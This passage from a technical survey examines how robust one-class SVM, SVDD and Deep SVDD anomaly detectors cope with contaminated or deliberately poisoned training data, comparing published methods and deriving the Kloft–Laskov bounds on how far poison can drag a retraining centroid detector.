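5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the marked records stay the same.

For a marked record, the line cancels the growth of the standard penalty as long as the record stays outside the boundary, and the record's dual weight is then zero. The line is never below the concave term it replaces, so lowering the convex objective does not raise the true one.

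The procedure takes two rounds on the simplified log of 999 nearly identical records and one odd record. At ν = 0.02, the odd record starts with a slack of 0.90, so with t = 0.5 the procedure marks it and retrains. The ordinary records now carry all the weight and score 1, the threshold rises to 1, and the odd record has no influence. The procedure then stops because another round would mark the same record.

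If the first round accepts a cluster, the cluster's records have no slack and the procedure never marks them. It therefore fails on the 200-record example at ν = 15 percent for the same reason as the eta procedure. Training from several starting points, or first training with a larger ν, might avoid this.

Kanamori and colleagues use a version that leaves out the µn worst-fitting points in each round. It stops after a finite number of rounds, because the objective never rises and there are only finitely many ways to choose which points to leave out, but the solution it reaches may not be the best one.

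Each round requires solving a quadratic problem in full, which *Unified SVM Algorithm Based on LS-DC Loss* (2020) gives as the reason robust SVMs take so long to train. Zheng and colleagues use half-quadratic optimisation instead, for the exponential loss. *Tightening big Ms in integer programming formulations for support vector machines* (2024) presents algorithms that find the exact optimum for two-class SVMs with a linear kernel. Exact methods are harder to use with nonlinear kernels, partly because, according to *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026), the ramp-loss SVM has no well-established dual.

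### Tests with scattered and clustered noise

Chen and colleagues tested three truncated losses for SVDD, including a generalised ramp loss, on two artificial datasets. Each dataset had two features, 300 normal points and 40 noise points (11.8 percent contamination). In the circular dataset, they scattered 20 noise points near the normal data and placed the other 20 at random within a small region, forming a sparse cluster.

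Standard SVDD caught 7 of the 40 noise points in the first dataset. Density-weighted SVDD caught 22, but accepted 18 of the 20 clustered noise points. All three truncated losses caught all 40 and rejected no normal points. The second dataset was banana-shaped, with 10 scattered and 30 clustered noise points. Standard SVDD caught 2 of these 40, density-weighted SVDD caught 9, and the generalised ramp loss caught 35 but also rejected 16 of the 300 normal points.

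The results show that a bounded loss can exclude a cluster, at least with well-chosen settings. But the comparison was unfair to standard SVDD. Chen and colleagues chose C for every method from a list whose smallest value was 0.05. At that value, standard SVDD can leave at most 20 points outside, so it could not have excluded all 40 noise points. A C of 0.025 or less would have allowed it to. All the noise was random, so the tests did not measure how the methods handle deliberately poisoned data.

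### How hard it is to choose the points to discard

*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) examines how difficult it is to find the best points to discard. Given n points and a number z, the problem is to discard z points so that a hyperplane separates the remaining n − z from the origin by the widest possible margin. The boundary is hard, so every remaining point must be on the side away from the origin. With a linear kernel, this is the eta problem as published, with z = (1 − β)n.

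The problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a set of points. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of points on opposite sides of the origin, and there is one extra pair. With l variables, z is l + 1, so a wide margin requires discarding exactly one point from each pair. That choice sets each variable to true or false. Each clause becomes another point, which lies beyond the margin only if the choice makes at least one of the clause's three terms true. Finding the widest margin would therefore solve the logic problem.

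Unless P = NP, the result also rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which would get within any chosen fraction ε of the widest margin in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. The proof does not show that a polynomial-time approximation is impossible for every given ε, although Ding and colleagues describe the result that way. The margins of solvable and unsolvable logic problems differ by a fraction that shrinks as l grows, and with 99 variables it is less than 0.2 percent. An algorithm that always came within 1 percent of the widest margin could not distinguish the two, so the proof does not exclude such an algorithm.

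The difficulty also depends on the number of dimensions growing with the size of the problem. In a fixed number of dimensions d, at most d points determine the best hyperplane, so software can try every set of up to d points in polynomial time. This is feasible for two features and a linear kernel, but it doesn't help with a Gaussian kernel, because the mapped records can span as many dimensions as there are distinct records.

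Ding and colleagues expect the soft-boundary problem to be at least as hard, but do not prove it. Even an exact solution might not discard the right points, because the widest margin may come from discarding two small groups of legitimate records and keeping a larger group of anomalies.

### Filtering the data with DBSCAN

Because exact selection is hard, Ding and colleagues filter the data before training. They use DBSCAN, a clustering method that takes a radius r and a count MinPts. A record with more than MinPts records within distance r is a core point. DBSCAN links core points within r of each other into clusters, adds any other record within r of a core point to that point's cluster, and treats the rest as outliers. The filter keeps only the largest cluster, and the user trains an ordinary SVM on it.

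They prove that the filter can recover exactly the clean data, with constant probability, under these conditions:

- The clean records are independent draws from one connected region with a smooth boundary.
- Every poisoned record is more than r away from that region.
- There are enough clean records to fill the region densely.

The number of clean records needed can be enormous. Part of the bound grows as (Δ/r)^(2D), where Δ is the region's diameter and D is its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. If Δ is ten times r, this factor is 10,000 for D = 2 and a trillion for D = 6. Ding and colleagues think the bound is probably too conservative, because a filter can be useful without catching every poisoned record.

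In practice, the user does not know the right radius. Ding and colleagues adjust it until the largest cluster contains all but z records, where z is the number of poisoned records. The filter therefore still requires an estimate of the contaminated share.

Keeping only the largest DBSCAN cluster easily removes a tight group of points far from normal traffic, because the group forms a smaller cluster of its own. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, however, DBSCAN accepted all 20 clustered noise points in the circular dataset. They may have kept every cluster it found, and if so, keeping only the largest might have worked better. Users who keep only the largest cluster should inspect the discarded ones, since one may be a nightly backup or other rare but legitimate activity.

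The filter would fail to remove the chain of harmless uploads in the office log, which are spaced 0.25 units apart. With r = 1, most of them have eight other uploads within that radius, which makes them core points at MinPts = 5, the value Ding and colleagues use. DBSCAN would therefore link the chain to normal traffic and keep it. Ding and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that poison stays at a distance.

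Their experiments did use deliberately crafted attacks, but on two-class SVMs. They poisoned 4 to 10 percent of the data in three real datasets of 1,520 to 8,124 records, and DBSCAN preserved accuracy considerably better than the other defences. Two of those defences, a filter based on each point's loss and one based on its nearest neighbours, identified almost none of the poison in the artificial data, with F1 below 0.1. In a two-class problem, an attacker can flip a record's label, placing it far from the rest of its new class, where DBSCAN can find it. One-class training data have no labels to flip, so these results may not apply to one-class methods.

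### Fitting several spheres

Normal data sometimes form several separate groups, and one sphere around all of them also encloses the space between. Blanco, Espejo and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description*, fit J spheres at once:

minimise Σⱼ Rⱼ² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − aⱼ‖² ≤ Rⱼ² + ξᵢ + Δᵢ(1 − zᵢⱼ), Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢⱼ ∈ {0, 1}.

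Here zᵢⱼ is 1 if record i belongs to sphere j. The large constant Δᵢ cancels the constraint for every other sphere. The detector accepts a new record if it is inside any of the spheres. Earlier methods alternated between assigning records to spheres and refitting the spheres, and could stop at a poor solution. Blanco and colleagues use an optimisation solver that searches the possible assignments and can prove that it has found the best one. They limited the solver to an hour for each training set.

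The method was first tested on artificial data with two normal groups and random anomalies near them, using 100 training records. The table shows the method's mean AUC over five datasets.

| Anomalies | Kernel | One sphere | Two spheres | Three spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0.483 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| 10% | Gaussian | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| 20% | None | 0.426 | 0.907 | 0.962 |
| 20% | Gaussian | 0.926 | 0.922 | 0.942 |

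Extra spheres help greatly without a kernel, but the gain is at most 0.016 with a Gaussian kernel, because a single sphere in feature space already corresponds to a flexible boundary around both groups. Most SVDD users choose a Gaussian kernel, so the smaller gain is more relevant to them.

The gains are larger on real data. On the Ionosphere data with 10 percent anomalies, AUC rose from 0.749 with one sphere to 0.845 with three. On data from segmented outdoor images with 20 percent anomalies, it rose from 0.753 to 0.920. Blanco and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation with labelled anomalies and drew the anomalies at random.

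Extra spheres can make a dense cluster of anomalies harder to exclude, because a spare sphere can enclose it while adding little to the objective. The kernel version requires each sphere to have at least 1/C records assigned to it, which prevents the smallest clusters from getting their own spheres. In the office log with C = 0.05, the minimum is 20 records, so the infected machine's cluster of exactly 20 can still get its own sphere.

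### Matching the variant to the contamination

For scattered outliers, a standard detector with a Gaussian kernel and a larger ν is the sensible starting point, since the published gains from the eta version are tiny. For a remote cluster, DBSCAN is worth trying first, provided normal traffic forms one connected group. None of these methods has been shown to stop a one-class attacker who places records next to normal traffic. The variants also have more settings to choose, and *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* lists sensitivity to parameters among the field's persistent problems.

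| Variant | What it assumes | Extra parameters | Cost | Can a dense cluster defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust one-class SVM | Anomalies are far from the mean image | λ and an alarm threshold | One convex problem | Yes, if it is denser than parts of the normal data |
| Eta one-class SVM | The user can estimate the share to discard | β | A convex problem per round | Yes, if the first round accepts it |
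| Density-weighted SVDD | Anomalies have distant neighbours | k | A neighbour search and one convex problem | Yes, if it has more than k records |
| Ramp-loss one-class SVM | Anomalies have more slack than normal records | t or µ | A convex problem per round | Yes, if the first round accepts it |
| SVDD with mixed exponential loss | Anomalies have more slack than normal records | b, τ₁ and τ₂ | Repeated reweighting and training | Yes, if it stays inside the sphere during training |
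| Exact choice of points to discard | The clean points allow the widest margin | z | NP-complete | Yes, if discarding normal records gives a wider margin |
| DBSCAN filter | Normal data form the largest cluster, and anomalies are separate from it | r, MinPts and z | A neighbour search and standard training | Only if it touches the normal data or outnumbers them |
| Multi-sphere SVDD | The user can choose a suitable number of spheres | J | Up to an hour on small datasets | Yes, if it gets its own sphere |

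## Using soft boundaries in deep one-class detectors

A kernel fixes the feature space before training starts. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to produce the features while fitting a sphere around its outputs. Earlier deep detectors mostly learned to compress and reconstruct records, and used either the compressed features or the reconstruction error to find anomalies. Deep SVDD was the first to train the whole network on a one-class objective. It also handles large datasets more easily than kernel methods, whose computing time grows at least with the square of the number of records.

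### Training the network and the sphere together

Write φ(x) for the network's output for record x, and W for all the network's weights. The soft-boundary version of Deep SVDD solves

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² − R²) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

over R and W. The first two terms are the SVDD problem with C = 1/(νn). The last term, weight decay, discourages large network weights. Ruff and colleagues train in this order:

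1. Run training records through the starting network and fix the centre a at the mean of the outputs.
2. Hold R fixed and adjust the network by gradient descent for a few epochs, or passes through the data. They used five.
3. Hold the network fixed and solve for R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training converges.

With the network fixed, the best radius R leaves at most a fraction ν of the training records outside the sphere, for the same reason as in the kernel methods. This limit holds immediately after step 3 but may fail during the next five epochs, because training changes where the network maps the records while R stays fixed. Solving for R again after the last epoch restores the limit.

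A simpler version has neither ν nor a radius:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

One-Class Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues propose for data that are mostly normal, pulls every training record towards a centre. A record's distance from the centre is its anomaly score, and the user has to set an alarm threshold.

Ruff et al. (2018) compared Deep SVDD, with and without a soft boundary, to a kernel detector on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). They trained on one class at a time with no contamination. Averaged over the ten digits, AUC was 0.948 without ν, 0.935 with the soft boundary and 0.913 for the kernel detector. On the photographs, the averages were 0.648, 0.633 and 0.648. The soft boundary scored slightly lower than the version without ν on both collections, even though they tried ν = 0.01 and 0.1 and reported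 the better result. They suggest that the clean training data may explain this, since there was nothing for a soft boundary to exclude.

### Why the farthest records dominate training

Some algebra on the objective suggests another explanation. Suppose νn is a whole number. The best radius then leaves the νn farthest records outside or on the sphere. Substituting it into the first two terms cancels R² and leaves

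(1/(νn)) × (the sum of the squared distances of the νn farthest records).

Apart from weight decay, soft-boundary training therefore minimises the average squared distance to the centre over the fraction ν of records farthest from it. With ν = 0.02 on the office log, this average covers the 20 farthest records, and the other 980 have no effect on it as long as they stay closer to the centre. At ν = 1 the average covers every record, which gives the version without ν.

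Kernel SVDD minimises the same quantity but can only move the centre, and moving it towards one outlier usually moves it away from other records. A network can instead move the outliers closer to the centre. Suppose the starting network places the 980 ordinary records at distances close to 1 from the centre and the 20 unwanted ones at 5. Each record outside the sphere influences the network's training in proportion to its distance from the centre.

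| ν | Records pulling on the network | Share of the pull from the 20 unwanted records |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 100% |
| 10% | 100 | 56% |
| 50% | 500 | 17% |
| 100% (the version without ν) | 1,000 | 9% |

Setting ν to the true contaminated share is the worst choice in this table, because training then only pulls the contaminated points closer to the center.

Whether the network can bring the unwanted records inside the boundary depends on what it can change. If they differ from ordinary records only in the volume of data sent, the network can bring them inside by giving volume a weight near zero. This also moves the ordinary records closer together, so it raises no term in the objective, and it reduces the weight-decay penalty. The detector would then accept later records with extreme volumes. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, by contrast, the similarity between the unwanted records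 and ordinary traffic stays close to zero throughout training.

After the next radius update, up to a fraction ν of the records can again lie outside the sphere, but they may not be the same ones as before. Once the network has mapped the contaminating records inside the sphere, the records left outside may be unusual but legitimate.

### Collapse to a single point

In the extreme case, the network gives the same output for every input. If that output equals the centre, every distance is zero and the best radius is zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. Such a detector cannot tell any two records apart, but it still satisfies the ν-property for every ν, because no record is outside the sphere and all are on its boundary.

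They identify three ways in which a network can reach this solution:

- **A movable centre.** If all the weights are zero, the output is the same for every record. If training can also move the centre, it can put the centre at that output. They therefore fix the centre in advance, somewhere other than the output of the all-zero network.
- **Bias terms.** A layer usually multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant, the bias. With the weights at zero, only the constant remains, and later layers can turn it into the centre. They remove all biases.
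- **Bounded activation functions.** Some functions that networks apply between layers, such as the sigmoid, level off at a fixed value for large inputs. If some feature has the same sign in every record, a large enough weight on it produces practically the same value each time, which then acts as a bias. They recommend functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has no upper limit.

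A constant column in the training data can reintroduce the problem. A column with the value 1 in every record works exactly like a bias in the first layer, so users should remove constant columns.

*RoCA* handles collapse differently, by adding a penalty when the standard deviation of the network's outputs falls below a target of 1. The idea comes partly from *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020). *RoCA* still fixes the centre after the first few epochs, because a movable centre easily led to a trivial solution.

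Even with these measures, the network can ignore a single feature such as volume. Its outputs still vary, so the detector has not collapsed, but it lacks the information to recognise one kind of attack.

### Pulling in, removing or pushing away

Training can also leave out the farthest records instead of pulling them in. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) use one such method, which they call "Refine", as a baseline. It repeatedly removes suspicious records using a group of one-class classifiers and continues training on the rest. A gentler form keeps the suspicious records but gives them less weight.

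Their own method, latent outlier exposure, also uses the suspicious records as examples of what normal data do not look like. It needs an assumed contaminated share, written here as p̂ (α in their paper, renamed to avoid confusion with the dual weights). Each record gets a label yᵢ, 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a normal record, and training solves

minimise Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ) Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢ Lₐ(xᵢ)]

subject to yᵢ ∈ {0, 1} and Σᵢ yᵢ = p̂n.

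The loss Lₙ is low for normal records, and the loss Lₐ is low for anomalies. For Deep SVDD, Lₙ is the squared distance from the centre and Lₐ is 1 divided by that squared distance. The inverse comes from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), which extends Deep SVDD to data with some labelled anomalies.

Nobody knows the labels, so the method alternates between guessing them and training:

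1. Take a small batch of records and calculate Lₙ − Lₐ for each.
2. Label the share p̂ with the highest values as anomalies and the rest as normal.
3. Adjust the network by one gradient step on the combined loss.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

In Deep SVDD, Lₙ − Lₐ rises with distance, so step 2 labels the farthest records. In the "soft" variant, a suspicious record gets a label of 0.5, and both losses apply to it equally. Their sum is lowest at a distance of 1, so training moves the record towards that distance from either side.

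With ν = p̂, all these methods can start from much the same set of records and treat them in opposite ways.

| Method | Effect on the farthest records | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Soft boundary | Pulls them in | None while they stay inside |
| Removal | None | Pulls them in |
| Latent outlier exposure, hard labels | Pushes them away | Pulls them in |
| Latent outlier exposure, soft labels | Moves them towards a distance of 1 | Pulls them in |

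Latent outlier exposure fails if the first guesses are bad. If a contaminating cluster starts closer to the centre than some normal records, step 2 labels those normal records as anomalies, and step 3 pushes them out while pulling the cluster in, so the next guess will probably be worse. Qiu and colleagues show that the alternation converges if the losses have a lower limit, but only to a local optimum. Small batches add more errors. With 10 percent contamination, the method labels 10 records as anomalies in every batch of 100, but a batch can easily contain 7 anomalies or 13.

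After training, the method scores new records with Lₙ alone, because future anomalies may not resemble those in the training set.

### Tests of latent outlier exposure

Qiu and colleagues first tried the method on Deep SVDD, using two-dimensional data with one normal group and two small clusters of anomalies that made up 10 percent of the points. Untreated Deep SVDD accepted all the anomalies as normal. Removal filtered out some of them, and latent outlier exposure separated them clearly. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* repeats the example with 100 points and describes the network. It had a bias term and a trainable centre, against the advice of Ruff and colleagues, and one hidden unit centred on each of the three groups. The network could therefore move each cluster almost independently, so the untreated version may fail more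 easily here than on real data.

Qiu and colleagues no longer considered Deep SVDD competitive for their main tests. The AUC scores below are for neural transformation learning, a detector that learns several ways to alter a record and checks how recognisable the altered versions are. MVTec contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects, and the video shows a pedestrian walkway.

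| Data | Contamination | Untreated | Removal | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| MVTec | 10% | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| MVTec | 20% | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Video | 10% | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| Video | 20% | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
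| Video | 30% | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

On CIFAR-10, latent outlier exposure recovered most of the performance lost to contamination; the same detector scored 0.957 when trained on clean data. On the video, hard labels did worse than no treatment at every level of contamination. Abnormal frames tend to come in runs of nearly identical images, and this clustering may have made the first guesses less accurate, though Qiu and colleagues did not test that explanation. Soft labels did better than no treatment in every row and are the safer choice.

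They also tested 30 tabular datasets at 10 percent contamination. On thyroid records, F1 rose from 0.434 to 0.824 with either kind of label. On a version of the KDD network data, F1 was 0.984 without labels, 0.891 with hard labels and 0.986 with soft labels. To contaminate the tabular data and MVTec, they took anomalies from the test set and added random noise as large as the anomalies' variation. The noise spreads the anomalies out, which makes them easier to detect than repeated copies of the same intrusion.

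### RoCA and a direct test of the soft boundary

*RoCA* adapts latent outlier exposure to time series. It cuts a series into short windows, and a network produces one output for each window and another for its reconstruction. If s and s′ are the cosine similarities of these two outputs to the centre, the loss is 2 − s − s′ for a normal window and 2 + s + s′ for a suspected anomaly. A weight μ on the second loss controls how strongly training pushes suspected anomalies away from the centre.

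The same paper tests one version that replaces the anomaly loss with a soft boundary and another that makes no allowance for contamination. It counts each anomalous stretch of a series as a single event and reports the average F1 over ten runs. The last column is for a detector that assigns random scores.

| Dataset | Anomalies in training data | No allowance | Soft boundary | RoCA | Random scores |
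|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOps (internet services) | 3.24% | 0.437 | 0.406 | 0.501 | 0.055 |
| UCR (various) | None | 0.563 | 0.509 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | None recorded | 0.158 | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.103 |
| WADI (water distribution) | None recorded | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.145 | 0.098 |

On AIOps, the only dataset with known contamination, the soft boundary gave the lowest F1 of the three versions. Its difference from the version that makes no allowance for contamination could be due to chance, since results varied by 0.07 to 0.08 between runs. RoCA's gain of 0.06 is more convincing. The soft boundary did best on SWaT, where *RoCA* suggests the supposedly clean data may contain noise, but its lead over RoCA is well within the variation between runs. On WADI, two of the three versions did worse than random scores, so those results are little evidence about the effect of contamination.

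In another test, *RoCA* added anomalies to the AIOps training set, from half to seven times the original number. At the highest level, which would bring the contaminated share to about 21 percent, F1 was 0.52 for RoCA and 0.38 for the version with no allowance. Each level had only one run, so the individual figures are uncertain, but RoCA also had the higher average over all levels, 0.54 compared with 0.41.

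### When the assumed share is wrong

Qiu and colleagues set p̂ to the true share of outliers in all their main experiments. They then varied both p̂ and the true share on CIFAR-10. When p̂ was off by five percentage points, performance with hard labels fell by at most 1.4 percent and was always better than with no treatment. Soft labels beat removal even when p̂ was off by up to 15 points.

That is reassuring for anyone with a rough estimate of contamination around 10 percent, but less useful when the true share may be well under 1 percent. On SWaT, where RoCA was sensitive to the assumed share, it did best at 0.1 percent. Results also depended on the weight μ. On AIOps the best value was 7, and with values between 4.5 and 6 the F1 scores of the ten runs differed by as much as 0.1.

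If p̂ is too low, training treats some anomalies as normal and pulls them in. Setting it too high makes training push out some normal records, which is likely to cause false alarms. Soft labels reduce this second kind of harm because the normal loss still applies to those records at half strength. Qiu and colleagues found soft labels especially robust to values of p̂ that were too high, so a user who is unsure of the fraction is better off using soft labels and choosing a higher value.

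### Cleaning before training or correcting afterwards

Two more recent methods do not change the detector's training procedure and do not need p̂. Masakuna and colleagues clean the data first. This raised Deep SVDD's F1 on six tabular datasets from 0.64 to 0.72, averaged over nine contamination levels. The gains ranged from 0.01 on credit-card transactions to 0.18 on one network-traffic dataset, where results varied widely. For four image datasets, the paper's two results tables give different sizes for the gain. The cleaning was less reliable at separating anomalies from normal records once contamination exceeded about 23 percent. In most cases it helped Deep SVDD more than an iterative method that gives suspicious records less weight during training, and combining the two worked better than reweighting alone.

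*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* presents a method for correcting a detector after training. The method adds T(x)/β to the detector's normality score, where T(x) is a separate assessment of record x and a larger β gives that assessment less weight. The default β is 0.5. For tabular data, T(x) can come from the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. The method calculates this factor on the new data being scored, so contamination in the training set does not affect it.

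With 10 percent contamination, the correction raised Deep SVDD's AUC on seven of eight tabular datasets, and the average over all eight rose from 0.69 to 0.76. But the local outlier factor alone averaged 0.75 and beat the corrected detector on four of the eight. A user should therefore check whether the deep detector adds anything before correcting it. The local outlier factor can also miss attacks that form a cluster in the new data.

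### Deliberate poison

All these experiments concern accidental contamination. The researchers added ordinary anomalies to the training data, sometimes with noise, or used anomalies that were already there. Masakuna and colleagues name deliberate poisoning as a threat, but they too contaminated their data with anomalies sampled from existing datasets. Ruff and colleagues did test Deep SVDD on images crafted by an attack algorithm, but they trained it on 780 clean pictures of stop signs, so they measured resistance to crafted inputs at test time rather than to poisoned training data. The task was to pick out 20 manipulated signs among 270 genuine ones, and AUC was 0.803 without ν and 0.778 with the soft boundary.

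The chain of harmless uploads from the office log shows why the results may not carry over. Removal and latent outlier exposure both act on the records that look strangest, but the first uploads in the chain sit at the edge of ordinary traffic, and some legitimate records, such as a rare overnight backup, may well lie farther from the centre. If so, either method would remove or push away the backup and treat the uploads as normal. This would train the network to ignore the differences in volume between these uploads and the rest of the traffic, so the attacker's later, larger uploads would also look less strange.

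## Estimating how far poison can drag a detector that keeps retraining

Kloft and Laskov calculated how far deliberate poison can move the boundary of the centroid detector, which is much simpler than a neural network. The detector flags any record that lies more than a fixed distance r from the mean of the training records. They identify it as SVDD with an outlier fraction of 1 (ν = 1).

Kloft and Laskov's detector starts from clean data and updates itself after every new record. If the record lies within r of the centre, the detector adds it to the training set and recalculates the mean. Otherwise it raises an alarm and discards the record. The radius stays fixed. They argue that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that a learned radius would give the attacker something else to poison.

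Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can only add records, but always knows the method, the training data and the current centre. Assuming this much knowledge is cautious but not absurd, because anyone who can listen to the same traffic can train a near-copy of the detector.

### Why the best poison lies on the boundary

A record that the detector discards has no effect on the centre, so poison has to look normal. In the office log, suppose the detector uses no kernel and r is three units, enough to cover nearly all ordinary traffic. The target point is an upload eight units above the mean. Of the chain of 20 uploads at 3, 3.25, 3.5 and so on, the detector accepts only the first. That moves the centre by only about 0.003 units, so the upload at 3.25 and all the later ones remain outside the boundary. The attacker has to send many records at the edge, wait for the edge to move, and then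 send more at the new edge.

Adding a record x to n training records moves their mean c by (x − c)/(n + 1). Only the part of this movement towards the target helps the attacker. Since x can be at most r from c, that part is largest when x lies where the straight line from c to the target crosses the boundary. Each such record moves c by r/(n + 1).

Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement D, which is the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by the radius r. The attack succeeds once D equals the target's initial distance from the *boundary*, also measured in radii. For the office log, that distance is 5/3, or about 1.67.

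### How many poison points one radius takes

If the detector keeps every record it accepts, each one counts for less than the one before. After i poison points in a row, the displacement is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

To drag the detector a distance of D radii, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000, moving it one radius takes about 1,718 points, two radii 6,389 and three radii 19,086. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the number of points needed grows exponentially with distance, which seemed to make the detector quite safe.

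A detector that never forgets cannot keep up with legitimate changes in traffic, however, so in practice operators train on a window of fixed size n. Kloft and Laskov consider several rules for making room for a new record. The simplest to analyse is "average-out", which removes one copy of the current mean. Each poison point then moves the centre by exactly r/n, however many came before it, so

D = i/n.

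One radius now takes 1,000 points and three radii take 3,000. Removing a random record gives the same result on average.

Most operators would recognise the rule of dropping the oldest record. Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent to average-out, but a short calculation suggests that it is less resistant to poison. The first records dropped are clean and lie around the original centre rather than the displaced one, so losing them moves the mean further. If the clean records average to the original centre, D after i poison points is (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 until the window is full of poison. The table gives the approximate number of poison points for n = 1,000 under each rule.

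| Displacement in radii | Keep everything | Average-out | Drop the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 406 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 1.67 (the office log's target) | 4,294 | 1,667 | 981 |

For short distances, the rules hardly differ. The exponential growth protects the detector only against targets that are far outside the boundary.

Removing the record most similar to the new one keeps the window varied and tends to make poison replace other poison, but the attacker can get around this protection by choosing which record to replace. Each training record has a surrounding region, its Voronoi cell, where it is the nearest training record. The attacker finds the point in each cell that would move the centre furthest, then sends the one with the largest effect.

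Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with windows of 100 normally distributed data points in 2 to 100 dimensions, sending 500 poison points each time. The displacement again grew linearly, slowly in two dimensions but faster than under average-out in 100 dimensions. They explain this by roughly estimating a cell's radius as n^(−1/d) times the radius of the whole sphere, for n records in d dimensions. With 100 records, that is a tenth of the sphere's radius in two dimensions and about 95 percent of it in 100 dimensions, so in high dimensions a poison point can land far from the record it replaces.

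### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

So far we have assumed that every new record is poison. On a working network, normal records also keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let φ be the attacker's share, the probability that a new record is poison. Suppose the detector accepts all normal records and that they average out to the original centre.

At displacement D, each poison point pulls the centre one radius forwards and each normal record pulls it back by D on average, in both cases divided by n. The two pulls balance when φ = (1 − φ)D, which gives

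D = φ/(1 − φ).

Starting from zero, the expected displacement rises towards this value and never passes it. Under average-out, after i records of *either* kind, it is

E(D) = (1 − (1 − (1 − φ)/n)^i) × φ/(1 − φ).

An attacker who supplies 5 percent of the records can therefore expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, even with unlimited time. One full radius takes 50 percent of the traffic, and the office log's target takes 62.5 percent. Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one. (The 2012 version of their paper prints the condition for a failed attack with the inequality reversed. The attack fails, on average, if the target's distance from the boundary is *greater* than φ/(1 − φ).)

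The same balance holds whether the detector drops its oldest record or keeps every record, so a longer memory delays the attacker but does not lower this limit. With n = 1,000 and φ = 5 percent, the centre moves 90 percent of the possible distance after about 2,400 records under average-out, and after about 10,300 if the detector keeps every record.

The limit applies to the *expected* displacement, and the actual displacement fluctuates around that value. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance and show that it vanishes as the window and the number of records grow. But for n = 1,000 and φ = 5 percent, their bound allows a standard deviation of about 0.024 radii, nearly half the expected displacement. An attacker who knows the current centre can wait until it has moved unusually far in the right direction and then send the target. The window size therefore matters after all for a target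 just beyond the limit.

### Adding an alarm-rate ceiling

The assumption that the detector accepts every normal record is unrealistic. As the sphere moves towards the target, normal records on the other side fall outside it. The detector discards them, so they stop pulling the centre back.

In a bad case, this can cause a runaway. Suppose half the normal records lie 0.98 radii from the centre in the direction of the target and the other half lie 0.98 radii away on the opposite side. With φ = 5 percent, the poison soon moves the centre by more than 0.02 radii, so the detector rejects the entire opposite half. The remaining normal records then pull the centre towards the target, and it settles about 1.09 radii from where it started, instead of 0.053.

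By that stage the detector is raising false alarms on half the normal traffic, which an operator ought to notice. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the detector stop updating and return to a safe earlier centre if the false-alarm rate rises above a ceiling τ.

The ceiling changes both sides of the balance. At least a share 1 − τ of the normal records still pulls the centre back. Discarding the others can shift the average of the accepted ones towards the target, but by no more than τ radii. Setting the pulls equal gives the new limit:

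E(D) ≤ (φ + τ(1 − φ)) / ((1 − φ)(1 − τ)).

| Attacker's share | Limit if the detector accepts all normal records | Limit with τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.020 |

The limits in the last column are higher because they allow for discarded normal records. In these figures, the ceiling itself carries no penalty for the defender. For an attacker with a small share, τ can matter as much as φ. At a share of 1 percent, a ceiling of 1 percent doubles the possible displacement.

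Both limits depend on further assumptions, some of which an operator can check:

- The initial centre comes from clean data. Attacks already in the log when training starts are outside the analysis.
- Normal traffic does not change. Each normal record is an independent draw from one distribution, centred on the initial mean and lying within one radius of it. Yet operators retrain precisely because traffic does change, and an attacker could wait for it to drift in a useful direction.
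- The attacker's share is the same at all times, and each record is poison or not independently of the others. Bursts of poison do not fit this.
- The detector uses average-out with a fixed radius.
- For the limit with a ceiling, normal traffic must be symmetrical about the centre along the direction of the attack, and the operator must know the true false-alarm rate.

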